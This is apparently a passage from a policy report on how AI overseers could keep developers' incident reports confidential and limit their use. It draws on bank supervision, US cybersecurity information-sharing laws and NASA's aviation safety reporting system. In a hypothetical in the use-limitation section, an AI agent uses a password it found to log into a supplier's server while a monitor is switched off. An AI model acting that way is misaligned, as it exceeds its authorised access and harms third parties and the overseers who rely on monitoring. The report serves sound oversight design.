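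Congress made an exception for bank supervision in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives privileged information to a bank regulator in the course of any supervisory or regulatory process keeps the privilege against everyone else. A bank can show its lawyer's memo to an examiner and still refuse to give it to investors.

The exception covers only the bodies named in the statute: federal banking agencies, state bank supervisors, foreign banking authorities and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that the protection spares banks from choosing between making mandatory disclosures and keeping their privilege. Congress forgot to include the bureau when creating it and added it only in December 2012, more than a year after it opened. AI overseers have changed names and duties even faster, so a similar law for AI should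 describe the eligible bodies by what they do rather than by name.

The statute does not settle whether examiners can compel a bank to hand over legal advice. Regulators say they can, but NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot. A voluntary AI agreement can avoid this dispute by stating that the company decides whether to share privileged documents.

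These papers matter to an AI overseer because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, so the most candid account of what went wrong may be legally privileged.

### What protects an AI developer today

Exemption 8 applies only to material about financial institutions, so a developer that gives records to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, relies mainly on Exemption 4. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that Exemption 4 covers commercial information that its owner customarily keeps private, at least if the government has given an assurance of privacy. A written promise of confidentiality can therefore strengthen a developer's claim to this exemption, even if the document containing the promise is not otherwise binding.

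Exemption 4 probably covers training methods, model designs and unpublished test techniques. It is less certain to cover an account of an embarrassing near miss, because the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information does not count as commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. CAISSI's own opinion of a developer's safeguards would need protection under Exemption 5, which covers some internal government deliberations, because CAISSI did not obtain that opinion from the developer.

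The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. A company can't sue directly under the Act, but it can ask a court to block a planned release that would violate it.

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use, and reports by employees under the law's whistleblower provisions. State officials may still send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but they must first give strong consideration to the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The exemption does not cover lawsuits, and it does not clearly cover voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses that fall below the law's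 threshold.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. Authorities must ask only for strictly necessary data, secure it properly, and delete it once they no longer need it. Early deletion reduces the damage from a breach but could leave later investigators unable to check whether the authority missed a warning.

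| Threat to the developer | A bank's protection | An AI developer's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records request for papers it submitted | Exemptions 4 and 8 | Exemption 4; SB 53 for three kinds of document; Article 78 in the EU |
| Public-records request for the overseer's opinions | Exemption 8 | Part of Exemption 5, for a US federal overseer |
| Demand in a US lawsuit for the overseer's opinions | Bank examination privilege, which a judge can override | The general privilege for government deliberations, which a judge can also override |
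| Demand in a US lawsuit for the developer's own factual records | None | None |
| Loss of legal privilege after showing papers to the overseer | 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | No equivalent |

The missing protection for legally privileged documents is the most serious gap, and a contract probably can't close it. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California, where many leading AI developers are based, ruled against a party that had given privileged documents to prosecutors, even though the government had promised confidentiality. A federal rule of evidence limits the damage. A company that deliberately gives a federal agency one privileged document may lose the privilege for that document, but it generally keeps the privilege for related documents unless fairness requires a court to consider them together.

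Until a legislature acts, an overseer should ask for a factual account that the company writes separately from its legal advice. Facts aren't privileged just because someone told them to a lawyer, so the company gives up less by disclosing them. The overseer won't see the lawyers' frank assessment of who was at fault, but it seldom needs that to judge whether the company has fixed the problem.

Bodies that are not regulators have different gaps in what they can promise. CAISSI has no general power to regulate AI developers, so it would struggle to claim a privilege that courts built around bank supervision. FOIA doesn't cover private auditors, such as those that the signatories of the September accord agreed to hire, so journalists can't use it to request their files. But the Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind the auditors' staff either, so the developer depends on its contract with the auditor,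 which a court order can override. Sharing privileged papers with an outside auditor also usually forfeits attorney-client privilege, although the D.C. Circuit held in 2010 that a company could share material prepared for litigation with its independent auditor without losing the separate protection for that material. Plaintiffs can also try to get a developer's logs from each additional body that holds them.

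### Silicon Valley Bank and the case against secrecy

The main objection to confidentiality is that it also hides the overseer's failures. The best-known recent example is the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

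On 28 April, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors hadn't grasped how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and hadn't made it fix known problems quickly enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. It had also changed the assumptions in its interest-rate models in ways that made the risk look smaller.

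Investors and depositors could already see large bond losses in the bank's published accounts, but not the 31 findings or how slowly examiners had acted on them. The Federal Reserve released many of the supervisory documents with the review only after the collapse, and only because it chose to.

Secrecy removed a source of pressure on the supervisors, though we can't say it caused the failure. None of the review's main findings was about confidentiality, and publishing the warnings might have started the run earlier. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the problem goes beyond one bank. He notes that reviews of three failures in 2023 found shortcomings that had lasted for years, under appointees of presidents from both parties. Supervision exists partly because outsiders can't see into banks, and Tarullo argues that outsiders have similar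 trouble monitoring the supervisors. This makes agency leaders less accountable to Congress and the public.

Tarullo also gives a reason not to read too much into such cases. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so people can blame almost any failure partly on supervision. AI overseers would face the same difficulty, since nobody has settled how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable. If their findings also stay secret, outsiders will have neither a standard nor the evidence to judge the overseers.

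One reason for secrecy in banking hardly applies to AI. The OCC warns that disclosing supervisory criticism can drive away customers and lead to bank runs. An AI company could lose customers and investors after a bad report, but it has no depositors who could make it fail in a day by withdrawing their money. Some technical details do need protection because they would help people steal or misuse a model, but that doesn't justify hiding how long an overseer waited before following up on a warning.

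### Expiry, and the proposals to loosen the bank rules

Supporters of confidentiality can reply that it need not be permanent. Under the OCC's proposal, once a record is 25 years old, the agency could withhold it from a FOIA request only if an exemption applied and there was also good cause, such as protecting personal information. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will be out of date, so disclosure would hardly discourage candour. It asked for comments on whether 25 years is the right period.

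Twenty-five years is far too long for AI. Companies replace their leading models within months, and the public would need to know about an overseer's mistakes in time to correct them. Even for banks, the proposal would do little for accountability after a crisis. The Barr review released the Silicon Valley Bank documents seven weeks after the bank failed. If they had stayed secret for 25 years, Congress would have been debating reforms without them.

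The review shows that a serious failure can trigger disclosure, but it is weaker because the Federal Reserve was reviewing itself. US law partly corrects for this by requiring an inspector general to examine the agency's supervision when a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. An overseer can also keep material from the public while giving a legislature access. Another statute on govinfo preserves existing privileges when agencies share information with each other, but doesn't limit access by authorised congressional committees or the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

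The 2026 proposals are mostly about whom banks may tell. The OCC says that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality, partly because they limit what the public can learn about how it supervises. Yet most of the changes would help banks do business. Simpson Thacher compares the OCC's plan with one that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued in June. Both would let banks share confidential supervisory information without case-by-case approval, on conditions that vary by recipient:

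- Affiliates could receive it without signing a confidentiality agreement.
- Service providers would have to sign one. The OCC would also require them to be incorporated in the United States and to accept its examination and enforcement powers.
- Candidates for senior executive jobs could receive it under a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would allow only one candidate at a time for each post, while the FDIC would require a job offer first.
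- Potential merger partners could receive it under a confidentiality agreement and after waiving claims against the regulator. Both agencies would cap the number of partners.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for banks, asked that its members be allowed to share supervisory information with outside service providers so that they could respond fully to examiners. AI developers may have a similar need, for instance when a cloud provider has to help fix a weakness that an overseer found.

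The OCC would also let banks share information with non-profits and trade associations, to compile anonymous data across banks or to support advocacy for a trade association's members. The OCC expects this to also help academic research. But the banks would choose the recipients, so a lobbying group could see material that an independent critic could not. An AI overseer that wants outside scrutiny should choose the researchers itself, or at least publish how it selects them.

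### Choices for the drafter

An agreement should first say what is covered. The banking approach is a good starting point. It would protect the overseer's letters and findings, the reports the developer writes for the overseer, and the overseer's copies of company records, but leave the developer's own copies under ordinary law. The developer should not have to guess whether its original logs have become secret, and people it harms should not lose access to evidence they could otherwise have obtained. The agreement should also say whether the developer may publish or dispute the overseer's findings.

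Overseers must also decide whether to keep the existence of a report secret. The Federal Reserve does this for suspicious activity reports, in which banks tell the government about possible crimes. It won't authorise the release of such a report, or of any information that would reveal that one exists, for a private lawsuit. This secrecy is attractive for near misses, because a plaintiff who knows that a report exists knows what to ask for. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if an overseer received ten warnings and ignored them. Publishing the number of reports and how quickly the overseer closed them, without company names, would preserve some accountability. With only a few frontier developers, though, even anonymous descriptions could be easy to trace.

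The period of secrecy should depend on the kind of information. The overseer's opinions about a developer's conduct could become public after two or three years, unless the overseer gives a written reason for keeping them secret. That period is a judgement about how fast the technology changes, and no study has tested it. Trade secrets need longer, but the developer should have to renew its claim, as firms do under the Federal Reserve's ten-year rule. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model shouldn't have an automatic release date. If an incident causes serious harm, an independent reviewer should get the whole file immediately and publish a report by a fixed date.

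The list of permitted recipients should name every type of body that may receive the information, including other agencies, contractors, foreign institutes and legislative committees. The overseer should promise to hold each recipient to the same confidentiality terms where the law allows, and to tell the developer promptly about any subpoena or records request. An overseer with no privilege of its own should tell the developer, who can then decide which papers to withhold.

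Overseers can often protect sensitive information best by not taking a copy of it. In July 2026, the US bank regulators said they would restrict how they send and store highly sensitive information and use alternatives such as reviewing it on site (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI overseers could likewise inspect reasoning traces or unguarded models on the developer's systems. They would have less time to study this material, and would need a way to preserve evidence in case the developer later deleted it.

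The regulators also promised to tell affected banks about a material data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless legal restrictions apply, according to an FDIC statement. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that this promise is in an unenforceable memo, while a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report their own serious breaches. A developer negotiating with an overseer should ask for a contract that sets the same reporting deadline for both sides.

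## Promising to limit what the information is used for

An overseer can keep a report secret and still act on it. A bank regulator that reads an internal memo, for example, can order changes or pass the memo to another regulator without making it public. AI developers also worry because the government that receives their reports buys their products and runs intelligence agencies that would like to use them. Use limitation, which restricts what an overseer may do with the information it receives, is meant to address these concerns.

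### Direct and derivative use

Suppose a developer's AI agent finds a password in a shared folder during an internal test and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. The developer reports the incident in confidence, giving the date, naming the server and explaining that an engineer had switched off a monitor to speed up the test. The overseer has promised that no agency will use the report as evidence against the developer.

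That promise bans direct use, so no agency may quote the report in a complaint or show it to a judge. It does not ban derivative use, which means using a disclosure to find other evidence. For example, if the overseer shares the report with a consumer protection agency, an investigator there learns which logs to demand, which week to search and which engineer to interview. Once she has the logs and a signed statement, she can bring a case without mentioning the report.

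In the starting case from the first section, the developer gains by reporting only if the chance of action afterwards is below 0.3. If a ban on direct use only makes investigators work harder, and so lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.5, the developer still stays silent.

A ban on derivative use is harder to enforce, because an investigator who has read a report may not know whether she would have looked at the same logs without it. US criminal law addresses a similar problem by placing the burden of proof on prosecutors. When the government forces a witness to testify under a grant of immunity, prosecutors can't use the testimony or anything derived from it against the witness, and they must show that their evidence came from an independent source. An AI agreement could place the same burden on agencies. They could meet it more easily if the overseer recorded when each agency received a report,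 and if any agency with an open investigation filed a sealed list of its existing evidence before receiving one.

A developer that expects an investigation could exploit the ban by quickly reporting everything it knows, then arguing that every later discovery came from its report. The agreement should therefore let agencies use any information they already had or can show they found independently.

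### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has written use limits into three cybersecurity laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack or a weakness, with each other or with the government.

The Act lets federal agencies use this material only for cybersecurity, identifying threats and vulnerabilities, protecting children, investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, and dealing with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. A list of permitted uses is safer for a company than a list of forbidden uses, because the company doesn't have to foresee each way an agency might misuse its data.

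A further clause bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the material to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. The clause also protects what a company does to meet mandatory standards, but not other conduct that turns out to be unlawful. Regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may still draw on one company's report when they write rules for everyone.

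The Act doesn't mention derivative use. An apparent earlier draft in the Cyber Policy Portal database would have barred governments only from "directly" using the material to regulate. The enacted text lacks that word, which gives a company a reasonable argument that the ban also covers derivative use. But the argument rests on one missing word, so a drafter should settle the point explicitly.

Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing an indicator or monitoring computer systems if the company followed the Act. But customers can still sue a company if its weak security let the attackers in. The Act also exempts the shared material from public-records laws, preserves legal privilege and shields exchanges between competitors from antitrust law.

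Under other clauses, also on govinfo, the Act doesn't affect authorised law enforcement or intelligence activities, or reporting duties under other laws. Agencies can still make lawful use of the same facts if a company disclosed them through another channel.

The 2015 Act has also been less durable than companies might expect of a statute. Congress set it to expire after ten years, in September 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods, mostly by attaching it to temporary funding bills, and has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. Paul won't support a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on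 social media companies, an issue that has little to do with threat data.

The latest extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

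One Senate bill would have applied the protections retroactively to the first lapse. Its sponsors evidently thought companies that kept sharing information during the lapse needed protection. A law for AI reports should state that whatever a developer discloses while the law is in force stays protected after it expires.

### The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require certain operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications companies, to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

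The permitted uses, set out on govinfo, are nearly the same as in the 2015 Act, except that agencies may also investigate and prosecute offences arising from the reported incident. The offender in an ordinary hack is an outsider, so this power rarely threatens the company that reports.

Governments may not regulate a company using information about an incident "obtained solely through reporting" to CISA, unless the regulator accepts a CISA report in place of its own. The ban covers unlawful as well as lawful activities, so in that respect it is broader than the 2015 clause. But the word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) counts 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies as of September 2023. If a regulator learns the same facts through one of those, the ban no longer applies. It probably also stops applying once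 a regulator follows a lead from the report and gets the facts from the company's own files.

The protection in court is the most useful part for someone drafting AI rules. No court or regulator may admit the report as evidence or make the company hand it over in a lawsuit. The same goes for drafts and other records the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Plaintiffs can still seek logs, emails and all other records. People harmed by an incident therefore lose only evidence that would not have existed without the duty to report.

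Under the sole-purpose test, though, a cautious company will keep its report thin. Engineers usually write an incident analysis to fix the problem, so it fails the test even if the company later copies half of it into the report. An AI agreement would avoid this if it protected the overseer's copies of company records, as the previous section suggested.

A separate clause bars suits against a company only if they are based "solely" on its submitting a mandatory report, so investors could still sue over the breach itself.

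None of this has had a real test, because the mandatory part of the law isn't yet in effect. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

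### Protected critical infrastructure information

Other organisations can report to CISA voluntarily and ask for protection under an older programme, which Congress created in 2002. They have to mark the material with a statement that they are submitting it voluntarily and expect protection. According to the definition on govinfo, "voluntarily" means the agency did not use legal powers to compel the submission. Material submitted to get a licence, or during regulatory proceedings, doesn't qualify.

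The programme's rules in the U.S. Code (2024) are the clearest example of a ban limited to direct use. If the company submitted the information in good faith, no government body or third party may use it "directly" in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Anyone may still obtain the same information in other ways and use it as the law allows. Under these rules, the supplier in the earlier example could not show the developer's report to a judge, but it could demand the server logs and build its case on them.

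Federal officials may use or disclose the information only for the programme's purposes, with exceptions for criminal investigations, Congress and the Comptroller General. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. These penalties help enforce the promise, but the statute doesn't give the company a right to sue if the government breaks it.

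| | 2015 Act | 2022 law | 2002 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Reports of incidents and ransom payments to CISA | Marked, voluntary submissions about critical infrastructure |
| Use by regulators | None against lawful activities | None if the facts came solely from the report | None outside the programme's purposes |
| Use in civil suits | Courts dismiss suits over the sharing itself | Courts can't admit the report or its drafts | No direct use |
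| Following leads | Not mentioned | Probably allowed | Allowed if the evidence is obtained independently |
| Use in criminal cases | Listed crimes | Listed crimes and those arising from the incident | Any crime |
| Status in early December 2026 | Expires on 11 December | Final rule pending | In force |

### Whether the protections increased sharing

The best figures concern Automated Indicator Sharing, the system CISA runs to exchange threat indicators under the 2015 Act. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022) found that non-federal participation grew by 13 percent over 2019 and 2020, but that the quality of the information hardly improved. The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, and the number of shared indicators fell by 93 percent, according to FedScoop.

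The Act was in force throughout, so a change in legal protection can't explain the rise or the fall. CISA blamed part of the drop on a single federal partner, which stopped sharing over security concerns about moving its data. The inspector general also criticised the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. In September 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that CISA had met the Act's requirements but still hadn't decided the system's future.

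These audits cover one channel, and companies also share threat data through private groups. According to Mondaq, inspectors general from several departments judged sharing under the Act adequate overall but found barriers to it. This evidence doesn't show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

The lapses offer a rough test. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have put off organisations that were not yet sharing much. Starks reports that 35 business groups wrote to Congress that fast sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. Neither is strong evidence, because Daniel was giving an impression and the groups were lobbying for renewal. Companies with established habits and contracts can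 plausibly keep sharing through a short lapse, but AI developers are more like the organisations Daniel thought might have been put off.

Candid accounts of an incident seem harder to get than technical indicators. P'ng cites Hive, a ransomware gang whose victim list the FBI obtained. Only about 20 percent of the victims had told law enforcement. Hive attacked targets in more than 80 countries, so the figure is weak evidence about US law in particular, but P'ng's explanations for the victims' silence are relevant to AI. Companies fear for their reputation, expect a burdensome investigation, don't know which agency to call and doubt that they will get anything back. Limits on use do little to address the last three concerns. An AI overseer probably also needs to provide a single point of contact and give developers something useful in return, such as an analysis of the flaw or a warning that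 other developers have seen it too.

### Uses to bar and uses to keep

The existing laws fit AI incidents poorly. Daniel thinks the 2015 definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. Control incidents that don't involve an intrusion may fall outside those definitions.

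The criminal exceptions are a bigger problem. The crimes listed in the 2015 Act include offences under the main federal law against computer hacking. That exception helps a company when an outsider attacks it, but it also lets investigators use the report to examine whether anyone at the company committed a crime when the company's own AI agent breaks into somebody else's server. So developers would have the least protection for some of the control incidents that overseers most want to hear about.

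A White House task force discussed possible changes on 12 November 2026, including standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. It also considered how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It adopted nothing, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

A new AI agreement should start with a closed list of permitted uses, as the 2015 Act does. It should also explicitly forbid the uses that worry developers most, because officials can interpret a phrase like "a cybersecurity purpose" too broadly.

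An overseer can promise not to use a report, or leads from it, to penalise the developer for the event reported, with exceptions for matters such as crime and concealment. Aviation regulators make such promises, as the next section describes. But the overseer must keep the power to get dangerous faults fixed. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. A promise never to use reports "to regulate" would make that impossible. The promise should therefore distinguish penalties for the reported event from orders to prevent a repeat, even though an order to withdraw a model may cost the developer more than a fine.

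Government purchasing is harder to deal with. A developer doesn't want to lose a contract for being candid, especially to a rival that looks safer because it reported nothing. But a department about to install a model in a hospital needs to know about any unresolved defect. One solution is to stop purchasing officials from seeing the reports or counting them against a bidder, while requiring every bidder to disclose unresolved defects directly to its government customers. The 2015 Act addresses a different danger, that agencies might make companies share threat data to win a contract. It gives agencies no authority to set that condition.

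Developers may also fear that intelligence agencies will use what they share in offensive operations. A report on how a model broke into a server would help anyone who wants to break into servers, and a model without safeguards would help them even more. The 2015 Act offers little reassurance because it doesn't restrict authorised intelligence work. An overseer can promise not to pass on models or attack methods for offensive operations. If National Security Agency staff take part in the testing, as the June 2026 executive order envisages, the agency has to make the same promise. The overseer should keep the right to alert intelligence agencies when a foreign government is attacking a developer.

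An overseer should warn rivals about flaws without sharing the underlying material. If a flaw affects several companies' models, staying silent leaves the public exposed. Under the 2022 law, CISA must turn incident reports into anonymised warnings where it can. For AI, a warning could describe the flaw and the fix while leaving out training methods and reasoning traces. Since removing the company's name may not hide the source, the reporting company should get a day or two to point out trade secrets before the warning goes out.

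An overseer can easily agree not to train government models on what it receives, because checking safety doesn't require such training. None of the three cybersecurity laws mentions this use, and an agency could argue that training a defensive hacking model on a company's traces serves cybersecurity. The agreement should ban such training by the overseer and its contractors unless the developer consents in writing.

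### Who can bind whom

An overseer can only promise to give up powers it controls. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a contract with CAISSI that bans direct and derivative use of the information. The supplier whose server the agent entered never signed the contract and can still sue. California's attorney general acts under California law, which a federal office can't waive by contract.

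The President can order the agencies under White House control to respect the limits, but a later president can withdraw the order, and private plaintiffs can still sue while it is in force.

| Form of promise | Other federal agencies | States | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or policy statement | Only those that join it | Only those that join it | Only those that join it |
| Executive order | Those the President directs | No | No |
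| Federal regulation | As far as its statute allows | As far as its statute allows | As far as its statute allows |
| State statute | No | That state | Mainly in that state's courts |
| Federal statute | Yes | Yes, within constitutional limits | Yes, within constitutional limits |

The cybersecurity laws show how Congress can bind all of these groups in a single statute. The evidence clause in the 2022 law applies to federal, state and local courts, regulators and other authorities. The 2015 Act requires courts to dismiss certain private suits, and it overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises, though not state rules on law enforcement practices. But an American statute can't limit what a foreign regulator does with its own copy, so a developer that reports the same incident to the EU's AI Office has to rely on European law for that protection.

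Until Congress acts, an overseer can partly make up for this by controlling who receives the report, since an agency that hasn't seen it can't follow its leads. Where the law allows, the overseer should have recipients agree in writing to the limits on use and the confidentiality terms. The Justice Department's signature would matter most, because it decides whether to bring most federal prosecutions. The agreement should also list the parties that remain free to act, so that the developer's lawyers know what legal risks the developer still faces before they send anything.

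## Promising not to punish those who report

Since 1976, American pilots who break a rule by mistake have been able to avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA, even if the aviation regulator learns of the mistake some other way. Similar arrangements cover airline employees, flight data and the airlines themselves. They have worked fairly well for individuals, but the best-known failure involved a company. This matters for AI because incident reports usually come from the developer rather than from one of its engineers.

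### A crash after an unshared warning

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to *Boeing 727-231* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates American aviation and also runs air traffic control, whose unclear procedures contributed to the crash.

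Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to the airline's new anonymous reporting programme. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that other United pilots and the FAA learned of the hazard, but nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, also found that military and civil aviation officials had worried for several years that pilots might misunderstand controllers and descend too soon. The FAA had not responded to those concerns.

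The FAA launched a confidential reporting programme in spring 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains why they distrusted it. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had collected reports of near misses between aircraft and promised immunity to those who sent them. It revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Pilots' groups also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from its near-miss research.

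So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it and NASA ran it. Before recommending it to their members, aviation organisations got the FAA to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. Leaving out the make and model made it harder to spot faults in a particular type of aircraft. By 1996 NASA was naming types in at least some alerts, such as one about a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747.

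Eisenbraun relays testimony that reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over. The FAA's programme had already offered to waive discipline, so the main changes were the neutral recipient and the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations. The figure comes from people who wanted to keep the system, and it doesn't separate the effects of those two changes. But together with the collapse of the earlier programme, it suggests that reporters need both a waiver and a recipient they trust.

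### What happens to a report

Take a pilot who climbs 400 feet above the altitude a controller assigned to her. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the process:

1. The pilot sends NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when she learned of it or should have.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with her name on it. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA, also with her name.
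3. NASA may contact her for more detail. It time-stamps the strip of the form that identifies her, returns it to her and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or the other people in the report.
5. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming her.

The strip is the pilot's proof that she reported. If the controller told the FAA about the same climb, the FAA can still investigate and formally find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported in time and she meets three other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she isn't competent to fly. And the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

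The FAA also can't use the report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. This ban is in a federal regulation, while the waiver of sanctions is in an FAA advisory circular, which doesn't have the force of law. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

This arrangement avoids the problem with near misses in the first section, where a company that reported an event nobody else had seen made action against itself more likely. The pilot's report never reaches the people who could punish her, so it doesn't raise her chance of getting caught. If that chance is 0.05 and a suspension would be a loss of 100, her expected loss from staying silent is 5. If she reports, the chance stays at 0.05, but she risks only a finding on her record. If that is a loss of 10, her expected loss is 0.5. She gains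 by reporting however small the chance of discovery is, provided that she meets the conditions and the effort of filing a report is negligible.

### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original terms were more generous. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, so a controller's report could protect a pilot who had not filed one. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and usually dropped the case if one did.

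In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver. Eisenbraun reports Bond's figures for 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but lost another 116 because of the immunity. Bond also complained that at least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He said the FAA already knew about most of the hazards in the reports.

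Bond's critics disputed how much harm the immunity had done. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the halted cases had failed because the FAA didn't or couldn't ask NASA within 45 days. He found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. Others pointed out that only about 3 percent of reports concerned enforcement matters. If the waiver were removed, people might also stop sending the other 97 percent, because they often couldn't tell whether they had broken a rule.

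The two sides compromised. The waiver now protected only the person who filed a report, and that person had to prove they had filed it. At first, anyone with a violation on record since the programme began in 1975 was ineligible for the waiver. The FAA later shortened this period to the previous five years. The FAA could also finish its investigation and record a finding. In return, it wrote the ban on using reports into its regulations.

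Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would reduce the number of reports or change who sent them, but the number grew. NASA received about 5,500 reports a year before the change, 2,568 in March 1996 alone, and now generally more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Air traffic also grew, and online forms made reporting easier, so we can't tell what the broader immunity would have produced. But an overseer can evidently get a steady flow of reports without protecting everybody who took part in an incident or promising to ignore what it learns elsewhere.

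### What the reports changed

Some effects are easy to trace. In one case Eisenbraun describes, a controller cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet at night. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. After his report, the second of its kind, NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. Because of other early reports, an airport resurfaced a dangerously slick runway and errors on charts were corrected.

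NASA says reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. They also helped persuade the industry to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that this pilot has a job. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, from more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports. An AI overseer should therefore expect to read many reports for each one that needs urgent action, and it needs staff who can do that.

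NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence that it improved safety consists of specific repairs and the judgement of people in aviation, many of whom benefit from the waiver.

### Employees, flight data and companies

The ASRS removes so much detail from reports that it can't easily fix a problem at one airline. The FAA has other programmes for that, and each protects something different.

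Employees of companies that join the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) report to a committee with one representative each from the company, its employees and the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the three to agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, though she may have to complete retraining. If she doesn't, the committee excludes the report.

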